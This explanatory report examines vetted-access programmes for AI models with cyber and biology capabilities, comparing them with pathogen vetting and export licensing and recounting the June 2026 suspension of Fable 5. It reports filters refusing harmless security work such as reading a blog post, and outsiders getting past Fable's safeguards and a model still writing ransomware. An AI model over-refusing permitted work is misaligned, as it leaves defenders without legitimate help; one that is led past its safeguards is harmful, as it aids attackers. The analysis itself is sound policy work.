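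Small companies can apply, and OpenAI's biodefense programme explicitly welcomes them, but some of the controls are hard to apply with a small staff. In a three-person biotech company, colleagues could easily guess who made an anonymous complaint, and the founder may have to be both the main user and the person who monitors use. OpenAI presents several of these controls as examples, so it may accept simpler ones, but it does not publish a version of them for small firms.

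Whether scientists outside the US can apply depends on the programme. A laboratory in Ghana that tracks Lassa fever could apply for Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI opened to qualified applicants worldwide. It could not have used Mythos 5.1 in September, however good its biosafety, because access was limited to the US. Anthropic did not say in its November invitation whether that limit still applies, so a laboratory elsewhere should ask before it prepares an application.

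### How the US decides who may handle dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the US may possess, use or transfer several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it, under laws that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002. It vets both the institution and each person who would have access.

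The institution registers first. It appoints a "responsible official", lists the agents, rooms and people involved, and submits plans for biosafety, security and emergencies. Government inspectors can visit before and after approval. A registration lasts up to three years and covers only the listed work, so a laboratory approved for anthrax cannot start working with Ebola without an amendment.

Each person who needs access then sends the FBI a form and fingerprints for a security risk assessment. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases. This usually takes about a month once the file is complete, though registering a new laboratory can take much longer. The law bars anyone who:

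- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses controlled drugs
- is in the US unlawfully
- has been committed to a mental institution or found mentally incompetent by a court or similar authority
- is a citizen of a country that the US lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident
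- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation

The government may also refuse someone it reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent group or of working for a foreign power, or when it considers refusal necessary to protect public health. These grounds leave room for judgement. Approval lasts up to three years, and the employer must still make sure the person has suitable training.

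An individual who is refused access has 180 days to appeal in writing, and an institution has 30. The appeal goes to the department that runs that part of the programme. The department's decision is final within the government and can then be challenged in court. In security cases, officials may rely on evidence that the scientist cannot see.

### What would transfer to AI models?

Published grounds for refusal would be the easiest part to copy. Developers sometimes have good reason to keep their tests secret, because an applicant who knows them can prepare a false story. That reason hardly applies to a past conviction, which an applicant cannot change by reading the rules. Fixed grounds also give an appellant something to contest. If the FBI has confused a scientist with a convicted namesake, the scientist can send the court record. If OpenAI refuses a team access for biodefense work without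 detailed feedback, the team cannot know which fact to correct.

Some of these grounds are not worth copying. A past commitment to a mental institution is weak evidence of whether someone now wants to build a weapon, and the ban applies no matter how long ago the commitment was. The nationality rule is also blunt, but it is much narrower than a limit to US organisations, since most foreign scientists working in the US can pass it.

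Checking each person would fill the gap that institutional vetting leaves, but a developer cannot do it alone. A private company has no general right to search FBI databases, so the government would have to run the check, as it does for access to pathogens. The FBI would also know far less about a scientist who has always lived abroad, and the pathogen programme registers only US laboratories, so it offers no model for foreign ones.

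Even a thorough check of records can miss a dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins went on working with anthrax for years after the risk assessments began in 2003. In 2012 the government added stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, including an assessment of each person's suitability before access and continued monitoring by the employer. Continued monitoring is easier for developers than for laboratories, because developers already monitor prompts. Developers can also cut off access within minutes, whereas a laboratory that loses its registration still has vials to destroy or transfer. However, a user who loses access keeps any protocol they have already copied.

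Scale is the main obstacle to copying the whole Select Agent Program. It covers a little over 200 institutions, because most biologists never touch a listed pathogen. Far more biologists could use a model to design proteins or analyse genomes, and a month's wait for an FBI check would be excessive for much of that work. Developers could instead borrow the idea of a list, naming the few capabilities that require a check of each person, such as help with making a virus more transmissible, and opening the rest to institutions after a lighter review. That list would be harder to write than a list of pathogens, because a user's questions about protein design can move gradually towards a toxin, whereas a laboratory either has Ebola virus or does not.

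## Which defenders are left out, and what do wrong refusals cost?

Defender exclusion occurs when legitimate security or biodefence workers lack access because the rules bar them, approval takes too long or costs too much, or a reviewer makes a mistake. Wrong refusals may be the smaller part of this exclusion, because people who can see that they fail the published rules have little reason to apply.

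### Who the rules exclude

Independent researchers cannot get access above Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and both companies reserve exploit development for the next tier up. A bug hunter whose reward depends on showing how far an attacker could get may therefore have to start or join a company. Even then, Anthropic limits companies on its Team plan to Defense Access. The Free plan gives no access to the programme, so a volunteer who maintains open-source software has to pay for a plan, and Mythos costs extra on the Pro plan.

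Missing certificates matter only for Red Team Access. An in-house team can offer published research instead, so a self-taught tester in a bank's security department has a better chance of getting access than one at a small firm with no CVE credit or accreditation.

Researchers who work under a pseudonym have a different problem, because Anthropic tells applicants that the name on their evidence should match the person it is verifying. Someone with ten years of findings published under a handle must either tell Anthropic who they are or apply without that evidence. The second option might work for Defense Access, which doesn't require such evidence, but applicants still face an ID check. A researcher who exposes criminal gangs or lives under a hostile government may not want to give a company their real name.

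Some exclusions depend on the service a customer uses. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, does not support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic requires, so for now only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can join the programme there. People who use Claude through another company's coding tool can apply only if that company supports the programme. Switching services usually solves this, though it may be slow for a hospital that has tied its systems to one cloud provider.

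Location is harder to change, and both companies consider it. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it in late June to a set of US organisations first. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

Foreign public bodies have been left out too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos before June 2026, although European hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a headline in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute tests models rather than defending networks,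 so the main loss was an independent check.

Small organisations may qualify for access and still get little from it. A rural water company could pass the identity check for Defense Access but have no staff who know what to ask the model. It would gain more from a scanning product or an approved security firm. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes another option for open-source projects. Since 8 October, projects that join have received free periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and their maintainers do not need direct access.

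### Complaints, and the figures nobody has published

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and security researchers began complaining almost immediately. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (TechCrunch, 2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, of IBM's X-Force security group, said the model refused anything even loosely related to security, "Even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same complaints, adds that the security veteran Matt Suiche found that just asking for secure code sent the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Suiche suspected the filter was reacting to keywords.

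Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards too broad, and it had made them broad on purpose. The filters block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, it added a classifier to close a reported loophole and warned that this would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

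Reports about the application process are fewer and mixed. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software wrote that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable. Anthropic's form sent the developer back to Cursor, where a reply said access was still being prepared and would go to Enterprise teams first. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom the filters blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Helton waited a few days. These anecdotes can't be used to estimate a refusal rate, partly because people with unusually good or bad experiences are more likely to write about them.

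There seem to be no published figures on how many refusals are wrong. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme rules give the number of applications, approvals or refusals, let alone the number of refusals that a second reviewer would reverse. In April OpenAI mentioned thousands of verified individuals, but that figure covers only the people who were accepted, not everyone who applied.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger Fable 5's safeguards on average. That average covers all users, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt security work. If 3% of all sessions involved security work, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and the average could still be under 5%. The figure also counts blocked requests rather than rejected applications, so it doesn't show how many applicants Anthropic turned down.

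### Can defenders manage with the public models?

Anthropic's answer is that most of them can. Its programme rules tell customers that they do not need special access to review code, patch known issues or sort through security alerts. In a more detailed account of Fable 5's filters, Anthropic divides cyber work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
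| Benign | Secure coding, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
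| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |

A hospital's IT department does mostly benign work, so it probably would not need to apply if the filters worked as intended, but they do not always do so. Anthropic lists malware analysis as benign, but in an October version of its programme rules it warned that the filters on its public models might interrupt such work, and advised people whose work was blocked to apply.

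Anthropic has since reported 60% fewer false blocks on cyber requests with Fable 5.1, a public model released in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported more cautiously that "some users" saw roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules, since ITPro reported that Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. That change helps defenders, but it also makes the reduction weak evidence that the filters have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

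The reply is therefore fairly good for people who protect their own code but weak for those, like the hospital's tester, whose job is to attack systems with permission.

### How far do open-weight models fill the gap?

An excluded defender can also use an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download and run. Criminals can use these models too, with no identity check and no one reading their prompts.

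The leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so anyone who downloads the new one still gets far more hacking ability than the previous version offered.

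A test score is only a rough guide to what a model could do against a well-defended bank, and the evidence that cheaper models match the gated ones covers a limited set of tasks. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic then found that many less capable models, including the older Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit that Fable had written. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the loophole was harmless, and the flaws were routine, so the comparison does not show that Kimi is as capable as Mythos.

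Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that much of the gated ability comes from the harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. A company in Prague reproduced the few Mythos results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness. If that holds more widely, gating a model protects less than it seems to, because anyone can improve a harness without a data centre. But the evidence is limited to those few results, because outsiders could not try to reproduce results that Anthropic had not published.

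Open-weight models reduce both the harm of excluding a defender and the benefit of keeping attackers out, though probably not equally. A criminal group can rent servers and use whichever model works. A defender may work for an agency or bank that forbids Chinese models, or may lack the money and skill to run a large model and build a harness around it. Where defenders find it harder than attackers to switch models, strict vetting hurts defenders more. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June, about 100 security experts argued that the US ban was disarming defenders while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, took its place.

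A tester who runs a model locally keeps a client's passwords and details of its unfixed flaws on their own machine. A hospital that objects to 30 days of data retention might therefore prefer a local model, even if it is weaker.

Anthropic already applies the same reasoning to loopholes in its safeguards. Its draft scale for rating them counts only what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, and uses Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, as an example. A loophole that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By that logic, the case for gating an ability weakens each time a comparable open-weight model appears, and a developer should review its tiers when one does.

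### Is the bottleneck access or repair?

What a wrong refusal costs also depends on what would have happened to the flaws that the defender found. Anthropic has been scanning open-source software with its own models and keeps a public count of the results. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
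| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside review, so not every report went through every stage. Some maintainers had asked to be sent everything.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical of the record. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Together, these figures give a repair rate of about 4%, compared with 12% on the dashboard's figures.

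Both numbers come from Anthropic, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Repair is slow but continuing. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. But the dashboard's count was 421 in September, according to an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so by that measure maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws. The ledger also gained 4,613 of its 7,349 entries in those two months, and many maintainers have had only weeks to respond.

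Open-source security is limited by the capacity to review and fix flaws, not to find them. More than 31,000 candidate flaws have had no outside review, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It has held back some confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers are the next constraint. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, which makes it harder for volunteers to know what to fix first.

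Organisations that own the code and employ people to repair it report fixing many flaws. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). These figures come from the companies themselves, which are large and well staffed. But the ledger excludes this work because it covers only open-source software, so VulnCheck's count cannot show that Glasswing as a whole failed.

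A wrong refusal probably does the most harm when the applicant has engineers ready to fix what the model finds, and less when the applicant would mainly send more unchecked reports to people like Stenberg. Researchers who test each finding first may be more helpful. Cornelißen's own scanning project checks every flaw and supplies proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That sample is small, self-reported and drawn from 15 projects, but it suggests that access like Defense Access, which lets researchers prove a flaw is real, could ease the bottleneck a little.

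### A hypothetical screen

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them intend misuse. The developer's screening catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. These numbers are invented because no real ones are available.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Approved | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

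This is a good screen by most standards, but 97% of the people it refuses are legitimate. Legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate means that far more legitimate applicants are refused than attackers. Interviews with refused applicants would therefore turn up mostly justified complaints. The screen also removed four-fifths of the attackers, and whether that justifies 499 wrong refusals depends on how much harm an attacker does compared with the good a defender does.

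### When should a developer approve someone?

Let *p* be the chance that an applicant will misuse the access. Let *H* be the harm the access would add if they did, and *B* the benefit it would add if they did not. Both are relative to what the applicant could do without the access, using the public models, an open-weight model or their own skill.

Approving the applicant brings an expected harm of p × H and an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B. Refusing adds neither, because the applicant carries on as before. The developer should therefore approve when

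p × H < (1 − p) × B

or, after dividing both sides by p × B, when

H ÷ B < (1 − p) ÷ p

The right-hand side is the number of legitimate applicants for each malicious one. It is 499 ÷ 16, or about 31, among the 515 applicants the screen would refuse, and 9,481 ÷ 4, or about 2,370, among those who pass. The screen is useful only if one attacker does between about 31 and 2,370 times as much harm as one defender does good. Below that range the developer should approve everyone, and above it the developer should refuse everyone.

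If each defender produces 1 unit of benefit and each attacker does 100 units of harm, refusing the 515 prevents 1,600 units of harm and gives up 499 units of benefit, so the screen is worth having. But there are ways to deal with a doubtful applicant besides refusal.

A lower access tier reduces *H* by leaving the most dangerous abilities blocked. It also reduces *B*, but often by less, since much defensive work does not need those abilities. If the lower tier lets an attacker do 10 units of harm and gives a defender half a unit of benefit, offering it to the 515 adds 160 units of harm and about 250 of benefit, which is better than refusing them. Anthropic's interim grants of Defense Access work similarly.

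Monitoring reduces *H* by cutting an attack short. Suppose it stops attackers after they have done a quarter of the harm, so that *H* falls from 100 to 25. That is below 31, and the developer does better by approving everyone:

| Policy | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone, no monitoring | 9,980 | 2,000 | 7,980 |
| Refuse the 515, no monitoring | 9,481 | 400 | 9,081 |
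| Give the 515 the lower tier, no monitoring | 9,731 | 560 | 9,171 |
| Refuse the 515, with monitoring | 9,481 | 100 | 9,381 |
| Approve everyone, with monitoring | 9,980 | 500 | 9,480 |

The real effect of either measure may be smaller. Monitoring helps little if an attacker needs only one working exploit and can stop using the model once they have it, and data retention may deter some defenders, which lowers *B*. A tier also reduces *H* only to the extent that its blocks work. After joining Anthropic's programme in April, Helton found that Opus 4.7 would still write ransomware, which Anthropic had said would remain off limits. Helton also thought the vetting was not very thorough.

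Open-weight models can affect both *H* and *B*. If they halve both, the ratio stays at 100 and the developer should make the same decisions, although every mistake matters half as much. If attackers use them freely but defenders' employers forbid them, only *H* falls. A fall in *H* from 100 to 30 would be just enough to justify approving all 515, even without monitoring.

The rule becomes much stricter where one misuse could be catastrophic. If *H* were 10,000 times *B*, the four attackers who were approved would do 40,000 units of harm, far more than the 9,481 units of benefit from everyone else. For help with the most dangerous biology, or attacks on a power grid, this screen would not be accurate enough to justify approving anyone. The developer would need much better evidence about each person, or a way to offer the benefit without direct access.

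Better evidence can also reverse many of a first screen's wrong refusals. In the earlier case where each attacker admitted does 100 units of harm and there is no monitoring, a reviewer could telephone a former client of each of the 515 refused applicants. If clients vouch convincingly for 449 of the 499 legitimate applicants and only three of the 16 malicious ones, approving those 452 adds 449 units of benefit and 300 of harm. This cuts wrong refusals from 499 to 50, but it requires 515 calls and admits three more attackers.

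## What does export licensing show about deadlines and nationality rules?

Vetted-access programmes are new, but governments have long decided which customers may have a dual-use product. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses most dual-use exports. It works to published deadlines and considers both where recipients come from and what they plan to do.

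### From filing to decision

Suppose an American manufacturer applies to sell a controlled machine tool to a factory abroad. Its application describes the tool, the buyer and the intended use. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security registers the application in its electronic system, it has 90 days to resolve the case or refer it to the President. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) set this limit, and *Part 750* of the bureau's export regulations, which covers the processing of applications, still contained it in March 2026.

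In the first nine days BIS can ask for missing papers, decide the case itself or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though they can tell BIS which kinds they do not need to see. Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If an agency misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

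When the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees:

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Agencies make their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee, made up of agency representatives, decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency that disagrees escalates the case | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, at assistant-secretary level, votes | 11 | 69 |
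| A dissenting agency escalates again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, at cabinet level, votes | 11 | 85 |
| The head of a dissenting agency appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

Only agencies can escalate a case. The manufacturer can at most present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee.

The 90-day process can take much longer than 90 calendar days because some delays do not count. The clock stops while BIS waits for an applicant's answers, while US officials check the foreign buyer, and while another government prepares a promise about how the buyer will use the product. A check on the buyer stops the clock only if officials request it within five days of deciding they need it. BIS can also return a defective application without action, and the count restarts from zero if the manufacturer resubmits it.

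Before BIS refuses a licence, it must send a notice of intent to deny. The notice gives the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. It also lists any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and names an official who can discuss the case. The manufacturer has 20 days to reply, perhaps by offering a less precise version of the tool. The denial becomes final unless BIS announces within 45 days of the notice that it has changed its decision.

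The manufacturer then has 45 days to appeal under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, or another BIS official the Under Secretary chooses, so the agency reviews its own decision. The manufacturer can request an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary may refuse. The appeal decision must be in writing, give reasons and come "within a reasonable time", which the August 2026 text does not define. The refusal stands during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The Under Secretary's decision is final, and the export-control statute exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on court review.

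### How long licences really take

In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments* gives a denial rate of only 2%. BIS presumably returned most of the remaining applications (about 13%, or nearly 5,000) without action. The denial rate therefore greatly understates how many applicants failed to get a licence.

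By 2025 the average had risen to 62 days, while the number of applications BIS processed had fallen by nearly 20% from 2023. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) cites these figures from BIS's reports to Congress. In the council's survey, 30% of companies believed that BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a moderate or great extent, compared with 47% for other export-control agencies. A 27 July letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), put the Commerce Department's staff losses at roughly 20% and cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

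Exporters describe much longer waits than the official average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 33% said more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with the worst delays had the most reason to reply. But the official average could also understate waits, because it leaves out applications that BIS hasn't finished. If BIS decides nine applications in 30 days each and leaves a tenth application pending for a year, the average stays at 30 days until BIS decides the last one.

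BIS faces few consequences for missing its deadline. President Clinton's order created no rights that a company could enforce, and Part 750 does not grant the licence automatically on day 91. An agency reviewing the application loses its chance to object if it misses its 30-day deadline, so it has a reason to answer on time. A similar penalty for BIS would be riskier, because the factory could then get its machine tool just because an official was away. Referring late applications to the President avoids that risk, but a president seems unlikely to review thousands of them.

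Publishing better figures would at least make delays harder to hide. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days and order an outside audit, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, BIS would have to report median as well as average times, count the applications it returned without action, and measure from the day a company first submits an application. The UK already publishes the share of applications it finishes within set times. According to its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), officials finished 66% of individual licence applications in one of its two computer systems within 20 working days in early 2026, and 92% within 60. About one case in 12 in that system therefore took longer than 60 days, which an average would not reveal.

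### Foreign colleagues and licence exceptions

US law can treat sharing information within the country as an export. If a manufacturer shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian engineer at its plant in Ohio, this counts as an export to India, called a deemed export. The regulations go by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and they do not count US citizens or permanent residents as foreign. The rule exists because the engineer could take the knowledge home even if the drawings stay at the plant.

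When BIS licenses a company to receive controlled technology, the licence also covers the company's regular foreign staff at the approved sites, so they do not need individual licences. BIS can exclude certain nationalities by adding a condition to the licence.

Under a licence exception, an exporter can ship without applying for a licence if it meets the conditions BIS publishes on the product, destination, user and purpose. The exporter decides whether it qualifies and risks penalties if it is wrong. BIS can also approve a foreign company as a Validated End-User, after which exporters can send it specified items without a new licence each time. BIS has 30 days to decide a request for this status. A Validated End-User resembles an approved firm in a vetted-access programme, because BIS reviews the recipient once instead of reviewing every transaction.

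### How a rule against spyware caught security researchers

In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added controls related to "intrusion software" to its lists. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The group defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take data or make a program run someone else's instructions. Members agreed to control the tools for producing, delivering and operating such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

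That distinction did not help security researchers much. The definition described what the software did, and spyware vendors and penetration testers often need software that does the same things. A tester's toolkit also delivers exploits, and a detailed report of a new flaw may explain how to develop an exploit for it.

The version BIS proposed in May 2015 would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for tools that could exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). It drew nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. An American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have had to wait for a licence before sending the company a working demonstration, and criminals could have used the flaw in the meantime. Under the deemed-export rule, a security firm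 might also have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with a foreign engineer in the same office. BIS replied that the controls did not cover published research, but researchers usually report a flaw privately first so that it can be fixed before criminals read about it.

BIS never put the 2015 proposal into force, but the wider Wassenaar controls still disrupted some research. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because Japan had adopted the controls, which made it legally difficult to move exploits out of the country.

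Wassenaar's members narrowed the controls in 2017, exempting technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS then wrote a new rule, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed to the controls. The rule includes a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which covers most destinations and private users but excludes embargoed countries and limits sales to many governments. A Chinese engineer at an American security firm can generally work with the controlled tools.

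An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The exception can therefore cover an export to the hospital's penetration tester but not an export of the same software to a known intruder. BIS relies on the exporter to notice planned misuse, so the condition protects honest testers much better than it detects buyers who lie.

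### The June 2026 directive

On Thursday 11 June 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so, according to a source at Anthropic.

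The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed an individual licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including in the US. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

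Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chip equipment to China, according to Just Security. In July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic therefore had none of the protections that a refused licence applicant gets, such as notice of the specific concerns and 20 days to answer them. It could have applied for licences, but foreigners could not have used the models while it waited.

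The order applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address in Texas does not show whether the user is American, and staff from a dozen countries may share a business account. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks.

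### The government's case and the objections

The government's stated concern was national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives this account and cites reports that officials suspected a group linked to China of already using the bypass. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

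Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said other public models could do what the bypass had allowed. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

The dispute was partly about how to treat a bypass that nobody has fully explored. Outsiders got past the safeguards within two days of release, and even if the first results were minor, officials had some reason to worry that later ones might be serious. But Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic later said that testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both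 the original and the repaired safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) counted 54 signatories on 15 June. SC Media later counted 126, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 on 16 June. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the security chief of Zoom. They argued that finding flaws in code is a basic part of writing secure software, that the models were "not uniquely good" at it, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also asked for an open, scientific process for judging such risks.

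Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, objected that some of the letter's signatories had previously presented Mythos as a serious threat and were now playing it down. Another critic, Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, noted that ending the order would still leave most defenders without Mythos's abilities, which Anthropic offered only to Glasswing members. Korman's point does not apply to Fable, which the public had been using for other work.

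Lawyers questioned whether the law on technology exports supported the government. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluded that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. Foreign companies can train a copy on a model's answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a weak argument for treating access as an export. People can similarly work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

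The order's scope was another problem. Lutnick based the order on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but called the worldwide scope unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

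### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first because it was easier to name its few users than to check the nationality of everyone who used Fable.

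Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. By then Anthropic's new filter was blocking the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

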